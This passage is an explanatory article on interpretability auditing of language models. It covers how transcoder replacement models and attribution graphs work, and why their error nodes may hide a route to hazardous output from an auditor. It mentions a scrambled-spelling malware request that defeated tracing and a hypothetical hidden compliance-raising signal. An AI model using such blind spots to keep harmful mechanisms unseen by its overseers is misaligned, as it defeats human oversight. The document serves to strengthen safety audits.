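# Replacement-model error nodes as a hiding place for hazardous computation

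## What is an error node, and why does it matter for a safety audit?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. One of its main tools for large language models is the replacement model, a copy of the network in which researchers swap components that people cannot read for ones that they sometimes can. The copy is imperfect, and researchers put whatever it fails to reproduce into "error nodes" as unlabelled numbers. Anyone who uses a replacement model to check for dangerous behaviour has to ask what the error nodes contain and whether a route to a harmful output could run through them.

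### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. The components in each layer take this vector as input and add their results back to it. Attention layers move information between positions, using a set of weights called the attention pattern to determine how much each position receives from each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and pass the vector through many simple units called neurons. The numbers a component produces on a given input are called its activations. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are given a higher probability of coming next.

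Neurons make poor units for an explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

### Features and what they leave out

The usual remedy is to learn a dictionary of better units. A feature is a direction or unit in such a dictionary that is active on few inputs and that people can often describe in words ("Texas", "rhymes with -it"). The commonest kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. It has far more features than the vector has numbers, but only a handful are active at once. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing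 The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the part left over by subtraction, where x is the true activation and Sae(x) the rebuilt one:

SaeError(x) = x − Sae(x)

Some error is almost inevitable because training rewards an SAE both for reconstructing x accurately and for using few features, and these aims conflict. A dictionary with no limit on active features could reconstruct x more accurately, but nobody could read the resulting description.

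An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model. To follow a computation, researchers want something that stands in for a step of it, and for that they use a transcoder: a sparse network that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders with 163,840 features each on the Qwen-3 family of open models. The error has the same form as before, with the MLP's output in place of the activation:

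error = true MLP output − transcoder's prediction

An MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another through it depends on everything else passing through. A transcoder bridges the nonlinear step, so a researcher can compute the effects between features exactly and add them up.

### From transcoder to replacement model

The method that most current work follows comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It begins with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each take their input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^ℓ stands for the feature activations at layer ℓ, the CLT's estimate ŷ^ℓ of the true MLP output y^ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and every layer below it:

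ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Each W is a learned matrix that turns feature activations at one layer into a contribution to the MLP output at another. Training minimises the squared distance between ŷ and y, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a production model at the time.

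Next they substituted the CLT for the MLPs. In the resulting replacement model, the original attention layers run as normal, but ŷ replaces y. They compared its most likely next token with the original's on varied text, keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the score. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model agreed with the original half the time. One reason for the gap is that errors compound. A small error at an early layer changes the input to the next, so the features there receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

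A replacement model that goes wrong half the time on such tokens is an unreliable basis for explaining any particular answer. So Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the normalisation denominators that rescale the residual stream, and hold these fixed. Then, at every layer and token position, they record the error y − ŷ and add it back to the CLT's output.

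After that the output matches the original's exactly, and the reason is a single line of algebra:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

At the first MLP, the sum of ŷ and the error equals the true output, so the next layer receives exactly the input it had in the original model. The same holds at every later layer, up to the logits. This match doesn't depend on how accurate ŷ is. If the dictionary output zero everywhere, the error would be all of y, and the local replacement model would still reproduce the original model's output exactly, but its features would explain nothing. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to image-generating diffusion models and also gets an exact match, up to floating-point rounding.

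The match also holds only for the prompt in question because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, the error terms are specific to one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the local model responds to perturbations as the original does. An exact match on the unperturbed prompt does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness.

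Evidence about the features themselves has to come from measures whose results the correction does not guarantee. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two of these. Reconstruction is how closely the transcoder's output matches the MLP's, and replacement is how closely the predictions of the whole uncorrected model match those of the original. The two can diverge, so good reconstruction does not guarantee good replacement.

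### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. In the design of Ameisen and colleagues it has four types of node:

- token embeddings, the vectors with which the prompt's tokens enter the model;
- features that are active on the prompt, each at a particular layer and position;
- error nodes;
- output nodes, which stand for the logits of the likeliest next tokens.

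An error node holds the whole reconstruction error at one layer and one token position. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a 20-token prompt gives 340 error nodes. Each node is a single vector, even if the dictionary failed to capture several unrelated things at that layer and position, and the graph offers no way to tell those things apart.

Edges carry numbers too. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

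A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activity changes the target's input, along every route that passes only through the residual stream and the fixed attention layers. An edge weight is therefore a direct effect, one that passes through no other feature. Indirect effects appear as chains of edges. For an error node the calculation is the same except that the error vector takes the place of the source feature's contribution. Because everything is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its total input (before the threshold that decides whether it is active). If, to invent some figures, a "Texas" feature receives an input of 10, the graph might assign 6 to a "Dallas" feature, 3 to the token "state" and 1 to an error node.

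Lindsey and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the Texas example when they prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, activity in the Texas features dropped, as the graph predicted.

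The edges out of an error node show how strongly it affects each later feature and the answer. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't use the graph to trace what caused the error. Lindsey and colleagues sensibly keep error nodes in the graph anyway, because they show how incomplete the explanation is.

Not every version of the method includes error nodes. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contain only token embeddings, active features and output logits, so they don't show how much the transcoders missed. Another version, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, adds a node type for attention, which the 2025 design treats as fixed. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents this work.

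### "Dark matter"

Researchers often call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", though they have not always meant the same thing by it. Chris Olah used the term in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes, for ordinary features that dictionary learning has not yet found. His team had trained an SAE with 13 million features on a Claude model. The SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops. Assuming perhaps a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah estimated that at least two orders of magnitude more features were still to be found. Most of them would be so rare in the training data that dictionary learning might never find them.

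A few months later, Engels and colleagues used the term for a directly measurable quantity, the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever it consists of. Ameisen and colleagues applied it to the mechanisms in the model's computation that their CLTs leave unobserved, which appear in graphs as error nodes. Like Olah, they attribute this partly to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model represents. An auditor should be slow to assume that this is the whole explanation. If the error contained only rare, harmless facts, such as facts about coffee shops, it would be little more than a nuisance.

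### The absence-of-path argument

Suppose that an auditor is checking a model for willingness to help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. On several test prompts she notices an active feature, F, that nobody can name. The texts that activate it most strongly have no visible theme. This is a common enough situation: one feature in an attribution graph about Michael Jordan, as Ameisen and colleagues report, responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. The auditor generates attribution graphs for her prompts, follows the edges out of F, and finds that they lead to a few formatting features and then peter out. She clears it. Her reasoning, spelled out, is this:

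1. If F contributes to a hazardous output on these prompts, some causal route inside the model leads from F to that output.
2. The attribution graphs show every route that matters.
3. The graphs show no route from F to a hazardous output.
4. Therefore F makes no contribution that matters to a hazardous output on these prompts, and the auditor may treat it as benign.

The argument is valid. Its first premise is little more than a definition of "contributes", and the third can be checked by inspecting the graph carefully. Researchers normally prune a graph before they read it, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, so this check has to use the unpruned graph. Calling F benign in general would also require the premise that the test prompts resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

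**Error nodes put Premise 2 in doubt.** Suppose F changes a later MLP's output in a way the dictionary does not capture. The graph assigns that effect to an error node, and no edge connects F to that node. The auditor would see F with no path to the answer and, elsewhere on the graph, an unlabelled node contributing to the answer.

The premise has other problems besides error nodes. The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they omit any influence that F has by changing where the model attends. By default they also omit inactive features, though F might matter because it keeps a refusal feature inactive. Both gaps would remain even if the dictionary had no error. Unlike these gaps, the error has a measured size (in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about a fifth of what the features had to reconstruct) and a known place in every graph.

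The problem is worse because F has no label, so the missing path is the only evidence that it is harmless. A label such as "closing brackets" would itself be some evidence of harmlessness, and the missing path would only corroborate it.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their circuits as only a partial account of the model's computation, and they do not make the absence-of-path argument. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method can sometimes flag worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its answers do not reveal, but they present their case studies as existence proofs and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A partial map is enough for an existence proof, because a route that researchers have found and confirmed by experiment exists whatever else the map omits. To claim that no route exists, an auditor needs a map that is complete in the relevant region.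 In an August 2025 joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

In one such case, which resembles audit work, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write password-stealing malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals. The model refused, and the features behind the refusal were clearly visible where its reply began. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal had come from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was far from typical text and a CLT is likely to do badly on such input. People who try to get around a model's safeguards write many prompts like this.

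## How much of the model's computation ends up in error nodes?

The scrambled malware request was an unusually hard input for the dictionary. The error is smaller on ordinary text, though published figures for the unexplained part range from a small fraction of one percent to more than half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers measure.

### Unexplained variance

The simplest approach is to compare the size of the error with the size of what the dictionary should have reproduced. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does this with squared lengths:

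FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here ȳ is the average of the true MLP output y over many tokens. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs ȳ has an FVU of 1.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their 10-million-feature CLT on the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 features active per token. For the 30-million-feature CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active. The larger model had the higher error even though its dictionary was three times the size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) had already found, in a series of OpenAI models that shared GPT-4's architecture, that larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error when the number of active features was fixed.

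Squaring makes the error look small. The square root of 0.217 is about 0.47, so the error vector in Haiku is typically almost half as long as the signal (the output's departure from its average). In the 18-layer model it is about a third as long. Length is more useful than squared length for reading a graph, because the weight of an edge from an error node is proportional to the error vector's length.

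These percentages don't measure how the error affects the model's output. A long error vector has no effect if no later component responds to its direction, and later components can amplify a short one enough to change the answer. The percentages are also averages, so the dictionary could still fail almost completely on some prompts.

With its errors left uncorrected, the replacement model built from the CLT with 11.5% error matched the original model's next token only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result. The test left out easy tokens, so agreement on running text is probably higher.

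### When one direction dominates the score

FVU can also look far better than it should. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace the problem to massive activations, which are a few entries in the residual stream that take enormous values at a few token positions. These values can be much the same whatever the input. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE can reconstruct one direction almost perfectly, so FVU counts most of the variance as explained however badly the SAE reconstructs the rest.

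The arithmetic is short. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU(total) = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

The first term is close to zero, so FVU(rest) is approximately FVU(total) ÷ (1 − w). In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 1 − w is about 1/890. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1. An auditor cares about the variance outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call the "content variance".

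The effect is milder in some dictionaries that researchers use. Gemma Scope 2, an open suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest, according to Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it*. Delisle and Tan found that the suite's error outside PC1 is about 2.1 times the total figure, which would mean that PC1 holds roughly half the variance. Normalising the activations substantially reduces the effect in some other released dictionaries. Leaving out the first token position can also help. This cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

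These measurements concern SAEs on the residual stream, whereas an error node holds the error in an MLP's output. The concern still partly applies because the transcoders in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* are also trained to minimise squared distance. A dominant direction in an MLP's output would therefore make them look more accurate than they are, too. This is most likely in early MLP layers because they write the massive activations. Anthropic's averages of 11.5% and 21.7% don't separate such a direction from the rest.

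Massive activations also distort a second measure that auditors might use, the harm done to the model by removing a feature. An SAE can rebuild PC1 from many different sets of features that each point partly along PC1 and partly in other directions, as long as the other parts cancel. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and can do a lot of harm. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most harm had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An auditor who began with the features that ranked highest on this measure would mostly be inspecting features that depend on the SAE's random start.

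Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in the affected models. But content error fell by only a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, which would still leave about 22% of the content variance unexplained, and by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

### Tracing influence back to the prompt

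Even a corrected FVU describes the error without regard to the answer. To find out how much of the answer depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues score the attribution graph itself. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a matrix A, in which the entry for a target t and a source s is the share of t's input that comes from s. Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of that path. A² therefore holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and the total is

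B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forward through the model. Each entry of B is the influence of one node on another along every route in the graph.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

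For example, a graph might have one feature, F. The output gets 0.7 of its input from F and 0.3 from an error node. F gets 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error node.

- Replacement score: only one path from the token to the output avoids the error nodes, and its strength is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- Completeness score: the output has weight 1 and is 0.7 explained, while F has weight 0.7 and is 0.6 explained. The average is (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.7), or about 0.66.

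The other 0.58 of the influence starts in error nodes, with 0.3 going straight to the output and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 passing through F. Error nodes have no inputs, so influence traced backwards always ends at a token or an error node, and the two shares always add up to 1.

Ameisen and colleagues give the scores for a real prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They built one graph with the CLT and another with per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute only to the MLP output of their own layer. Each dictionary had 10 million features.

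| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores differ widely. Path length explains most of the difference. On another prompt, an analogy between capitals and countries, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If every step preserved 80% of the influence in the first case and 78% in the second, the share remaining at the output would be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. This calculation is rough and uses path lengths from a different prompt, but the results are close to the published scores.

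If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a five-step chain would keep 33% and a ten-step chain 11%. So a harmful answer that the model works out through many intermediate steps would probably be harder to trace back to the prompt than one it recalls directly.

The CLT's shorter paths have a drawback. On the analogy prompt, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another across layers, which the CLT graph doesn't show. If the original model works that way, the CLT is less faithful to it in this respect, despite having the better replacement score.

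The replacement score is the more relevant of the two scores for the absence-of-path argument because an auditor needs whole routes. Even the better graph leaves 39% of the influence untraced to the prompt. The replacement score also has weaknesses.

Using absolute values to measure the error nodes' share of a feature's input treats promotion and suppression alike. Suppose, hypothetically, that a refusal feature receives +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error node. The error node accounts for only 5% of the unsigned input, but it supplies half of the net input of 2. If the feature needs an input of 1.5 to become active, it is active only because of the error node, which would be hard to tell from the graph's 95% completeness at this node.

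The score also counts every feature as explained, even one that nobody can name, so the auditor's mysterious F would raise it as much as a "Texas" feature would. A dictionary can therefore score better by using more features at once, although somebody would still have to interpret the extra ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four rules for choosing which features a transcoder may activate, using the same 100 prompts for each. The JumpReLU rule had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the rule activating 452 features per token, against 360 for the winner, which gave influence more paths through features. Good scores on other tests don't guarantee that features are meaningful either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting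 points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Some evidence suggests that influence in the graph corresponds to influence in the model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. But they didn't remove error nodes, so the result doesn't show that the graph is equally accurate about the error nodes' influence.

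### What pruning adds

The graph that a researcher actually reads explains less than these scores suggest. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This removes all but about one edge in 500. When they score a pruned graph, they count the discarded nodes as errors. They show the effect on a prompt where the model completes an acronym for the "International Advanced Security Group":

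| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold restores most of what pruning removes, but it doesn't reverse the reconstruction error. Some cuts happen before pruning. When Hanna and Ameisen used the open-source circuit-tracer library on the Qwen-3 models, they computed incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. They considered the remaining nodes unlikely to be important. That is reasonable for explaining a typical answer, but an auditor who asks for the "unpruned" graph should check whether the software has already left something out.

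When a graph has several output nodes, the pruning algorithm weights each one by the probability of its token. A feature that affects only a hazardous token with a 1% chance of coming next would get very little weight, and pruning would probably remove it. An auditor would do better to build the graph for the hazardous token itself.

### Loss measured as training compute

Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse a model performs when it runs on an SAE's reconstruction of its activations. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, about five-sixths of the way through the model. Then they replaced the true activations with the reconstruction and measured the loss, which is the average penalty for giving too little probability to the actual next token. The loss was as bad as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's accompanying article,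 *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), suggested that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

Gao and colleagues chose this unusual unit because the standard one is too generous. Researchers had usually reported the fraction of loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when the researcher sets the activations to zero. This damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Against this baseline, the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, even though the same substitution raised the loss to that of a model trained with one-tenth of the compute. Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a very large difference in training compute.

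A smaller open SAE shows the same contrast. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the activations ablated. The SAE therefore recovers 9.39 ÷ 9.50, or 0.99, of the loss added by ablation, yet it leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. If the losses use the usual natural-log units, the 0.11 rise with the SAE corresponds to a drop of about a tenth in the typical probability the model gives the correct token.

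The GPT-4 result is now mostly of historical interest, and it doesn't translate directly into a figure for error nodes. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything earlier layers have computed, so its errors affect all of that. A transcoder's errors leave the rest of the residual stream intact, but a replacement model has transcoders at every MLP layer, and their errors compound.

Averaging over text is a problem for the compute measure too. Suppose a dictionary omitted something the model needs for one token in a million, and the omission raised the loss on that token by 10. The average loss would rise by 0.00001, far too little to notice. Knowledge of how to make a particular toxin might come up about that rarely in ordinary text.

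## Is the error random noise, or does it have structure?

A large error vector may hide nothing. If a dictionary's errors were random noise, they would have no consistent relation to what the model was processing, and no learned mechanism could depend on them. Engels and colleagues tested whether the errors are random by measuring how well they could predict an SAE's error from its input activation.

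### Predicting the error from the activation

The error is strictly deterministic, because the same activation always gives the same error. The test for structure is whether a linear function of the activation can predict the error.

Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for the residual streams of three open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of them and scored them on the rest using R², where 0 means a prediction is no better than always guessing the average and 1 means it is perfect.

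One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation x, using a single learned vector a:

a · x ≈ ‖SaeError(x)‖²

R² was between 70% and 95% for most SAEs, and lower in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors (token identity, the number of active features, the length of x and the model's loss) predicted the error's length less well than x itself did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

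Predicting the whole error vector is harder, because the formula has to get its direction right too. Here the regression learns a matrix B:

B x ≈ SaeError(x)

R² ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for SAEs that had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once. Engels and colleagues infer that the activations contain large linear subspaces that an SAE mostly fails to learn.

Shrinkage alone can't explain the structure in the error. The Gemma SAEs produce reconstructions about 10% shorter than the true activations, so part of the error points along x. If B had learned only this, its predictions would have a cosine similarity with x close to 1, but the actual figure was around 0.5.

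The paper's abstract describes the vector result as "about half" of the error. Shi and colleagues advise against reading this as half of the error's total variance, because the R² is an average over coordinates whose variances may differ widely. They add that a predictable error is not necessarily interpretable. B could predict a component of the error perfectly without showing what that component means.

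### Errors that persist as dictionaries grow

The SAEs available for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B range from about 16,000 features to about a million. Engels and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs make their errors on different tokens by predicting a large SAE's squared error on each token as a constant multiple of a small SAE's. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size grew. An SAE about 60 times larger mostly makes smaller errors on the same tokens. An auditor who trains a larger SAE because one prompt had many error nodes should expect that prompt to remain among the worst.

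The regression also gives a way to divide the error. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, B x, the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. As the layer-20 SAEs grew, with about 60 features active per token, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the variance left unexplained by the SAE alone and a flat line to the variance still unexplained after adding the linear prediction. With W for the number of features, these are:

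FVU (SAE alone) = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

FVU (SAE plus linear prediction) = 0.122

The term that falls with W is their estimate of "absent features", meaning those that a larger SAE would learn. The gap between the two constants, 0.186 − 0.122 = 0.064, is linear error that would remain however large the SAE became. Putting widths into the formulas gives these shares of the total variance:

| SAE width | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
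|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 1 million | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

On these figures, the nonlinear part grows from about two-fifths of the error to more than half, simply because the rest gets smaller.

The bottom row is less reliable than the others. No SAE in the study had more than about a million features, and Shi and colleagues point out that a constant in a fitted curve does not prove that the error is irreducible for every method. The constants also come from only one layer and one level of sparsity. The nonlinear error falls when the SAE can use more features at once. It also seemed to fall with width at some other layers, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

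### Do linear and nonlinear error differ in kind?

A regression splits any vector into a predicted part and a remainder, so the split alone doesn't show that the parts have different origins. Engels and colleagues looked for differences between the two parts, starting with a test that sums of sparse features should pass.

Suppose a vector x is the sum of two perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength. If the features have unit directions d₁ and d₂ and strengths 3 and 4, let a = 3d₁ + 4d₂. Then a · x is 9 when only the first feature is on, 16 when only the second is on and 25 when both are, which is exactly the squared length of x in each case. The match becomes approximate when features overlap or vary in strength, but the squared length of a vector made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should still be easy to predict linearly.

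Across 329 SAEs, the original activations scored almost perfectly and the linear error scored well, but the nonlinear error scored notably lower. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

Next they took the error of one 16,000-feature SAE at layer 20, whose linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the SAE for the nonlinear error left 59%. To score interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to predict whether the feature would be active on other texts. Across 1,000 features from each SAE, those from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher on average.

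These gaps support the same conclusion as the length test, but they are small and come from a single SAE. Neither part was easy to break into sparse features. The second SAE explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, but this doesn't show that the error contains real features, because a large dictionary that can choose a few directions separately for each vector will fit some of the variance even in pure noise.

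Finally, Engels and colleagues inserted an SAE's reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B, which raised the model's loss. Adding back either part of the error reversed some of the increase, roughly in proportion to that part's size (perhaps slightly more than proportionally for the linear error). So the nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. But this result doesn't show where the nonlinear error comes from, because adding it back would also improve predictions if it only cancelled the SAE's own mistakes.

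### What the error might be made of

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction leaves three terms:

SaeError(x) = absent features + dense component + introduced error

They use "introduced error" to mean the gap between the true features the SAE has learned and its imperfect estimates of them. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error.

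The researchers tested the method on synthetic data because a real model's true features are unknown. As stand-in activations, they used an SAE's own outputs, which are sparse sums of known directions. They then hid some of the features from the SAE, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The method therefore relies on real activations being arranged somewhat like SAE features, which is plausible but is also part of what needs explaining. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents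 in GPT-2* partly supports this assumption. Its synthetic activations closely resembled real ones once they matched the sparsity and the angles between features, but small disturbances to real activations still affected the model less.

**Absent features**, which are dark matter in Olah's sense, would be the most hopeful explanation for an auditor. A larger dictionary, or one trained on the right text, could in principle give a hidden mechanism's features their own nodes, which people could then inspect like any others. In practice, it is hard to know that such a feature exists before someone finds it.

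A dense component is harder to deal with, and there is good evidence that models have one. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) studied the SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were by-products of training. These features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line in the residual stream. When Sun and Stolfo removed the subspace that these features span and retrained the SAEs, few new dense features appeared, which suggests that the density comes from the model rather than the SAE. Some of the features track position in the text, some bind information to its context, and others regulate how spread out the model's predictions are.

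SAEs did manage to represent those dense signals, but an SAE that can use only a few dozen features per token may leave others partly in the error. Gao and colleagues, whose reconstruction error also levelled off at a constant as their SAEs grew, suspected a similar cause. Shi and colleagues recount that Gao's team trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell far more slowly with width on the noise (an exponent of about −0.04) than on the real activations (about −0.26), so the error from a noise-like component in the activations would look almost constant as width grows.

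Some structure is neither sparse nor noise-like. Researchers have found that models represent days, months and years on circles, and that a model can track a running count of characters along a curved path. A dictionary of straight directions has to approximate a curve in pieces, and whatever the pieces miss goes into the error. Shi and colleagues caution that this does not by itself explain a permanent floor on the error, since adding features could make the pieces finer.

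If a harmful mechanism used dense or curved structure, a wider dictionary of the same kind might never isolate it, and looking at the texts that activate it most would not help much either. For example, a hypothetical signal that builds up over a long conversation and makes the model more compliant would be present to some degree on nearly every token, so no short list of examples would show what it does.

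Introduced error, by contrast, contains no mechanism of the model's own, but it still distorts the graph. Suppose feature F adds 3 to a later feature's input, but the transcoder gives its contribution as 5. The error node would supply −2 to correct this, and a reader would see an exaggerated path from F and an unexplained negative influence. If the transcoder gave the contribution as 1, the error node would supply the missing 2, and F would look less important than it is.

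It is uncertain how much of the error this fairly innocent explanation covers. One likely source of introduced error is the SAE's encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better combination of the same number of features. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed, so the encoder is not the main source of the nonlinear error. The source may be the learned directions, or the nonlinear error may include more of the model's own structure than the proposed division implies.

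They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each reconstruction accounted for 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error. A small part of the error therefore has identifiable upstream causes.

All these estimates describe typical text, and a sample of 247,000 activations would probably contain no example of a mechanism active on one token in a million.

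### The dispute over "pathological" errors

If SAE errors were random noise, they should disturb a model about as much as a random vector of the same length. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they disturbed GPT-2 small much more, and called them pathological. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens. They moved an activation either to its SAE reconstruction or the same distance in a random direction, and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. They found the same gap, but argued that the random directions were a poor baseline.

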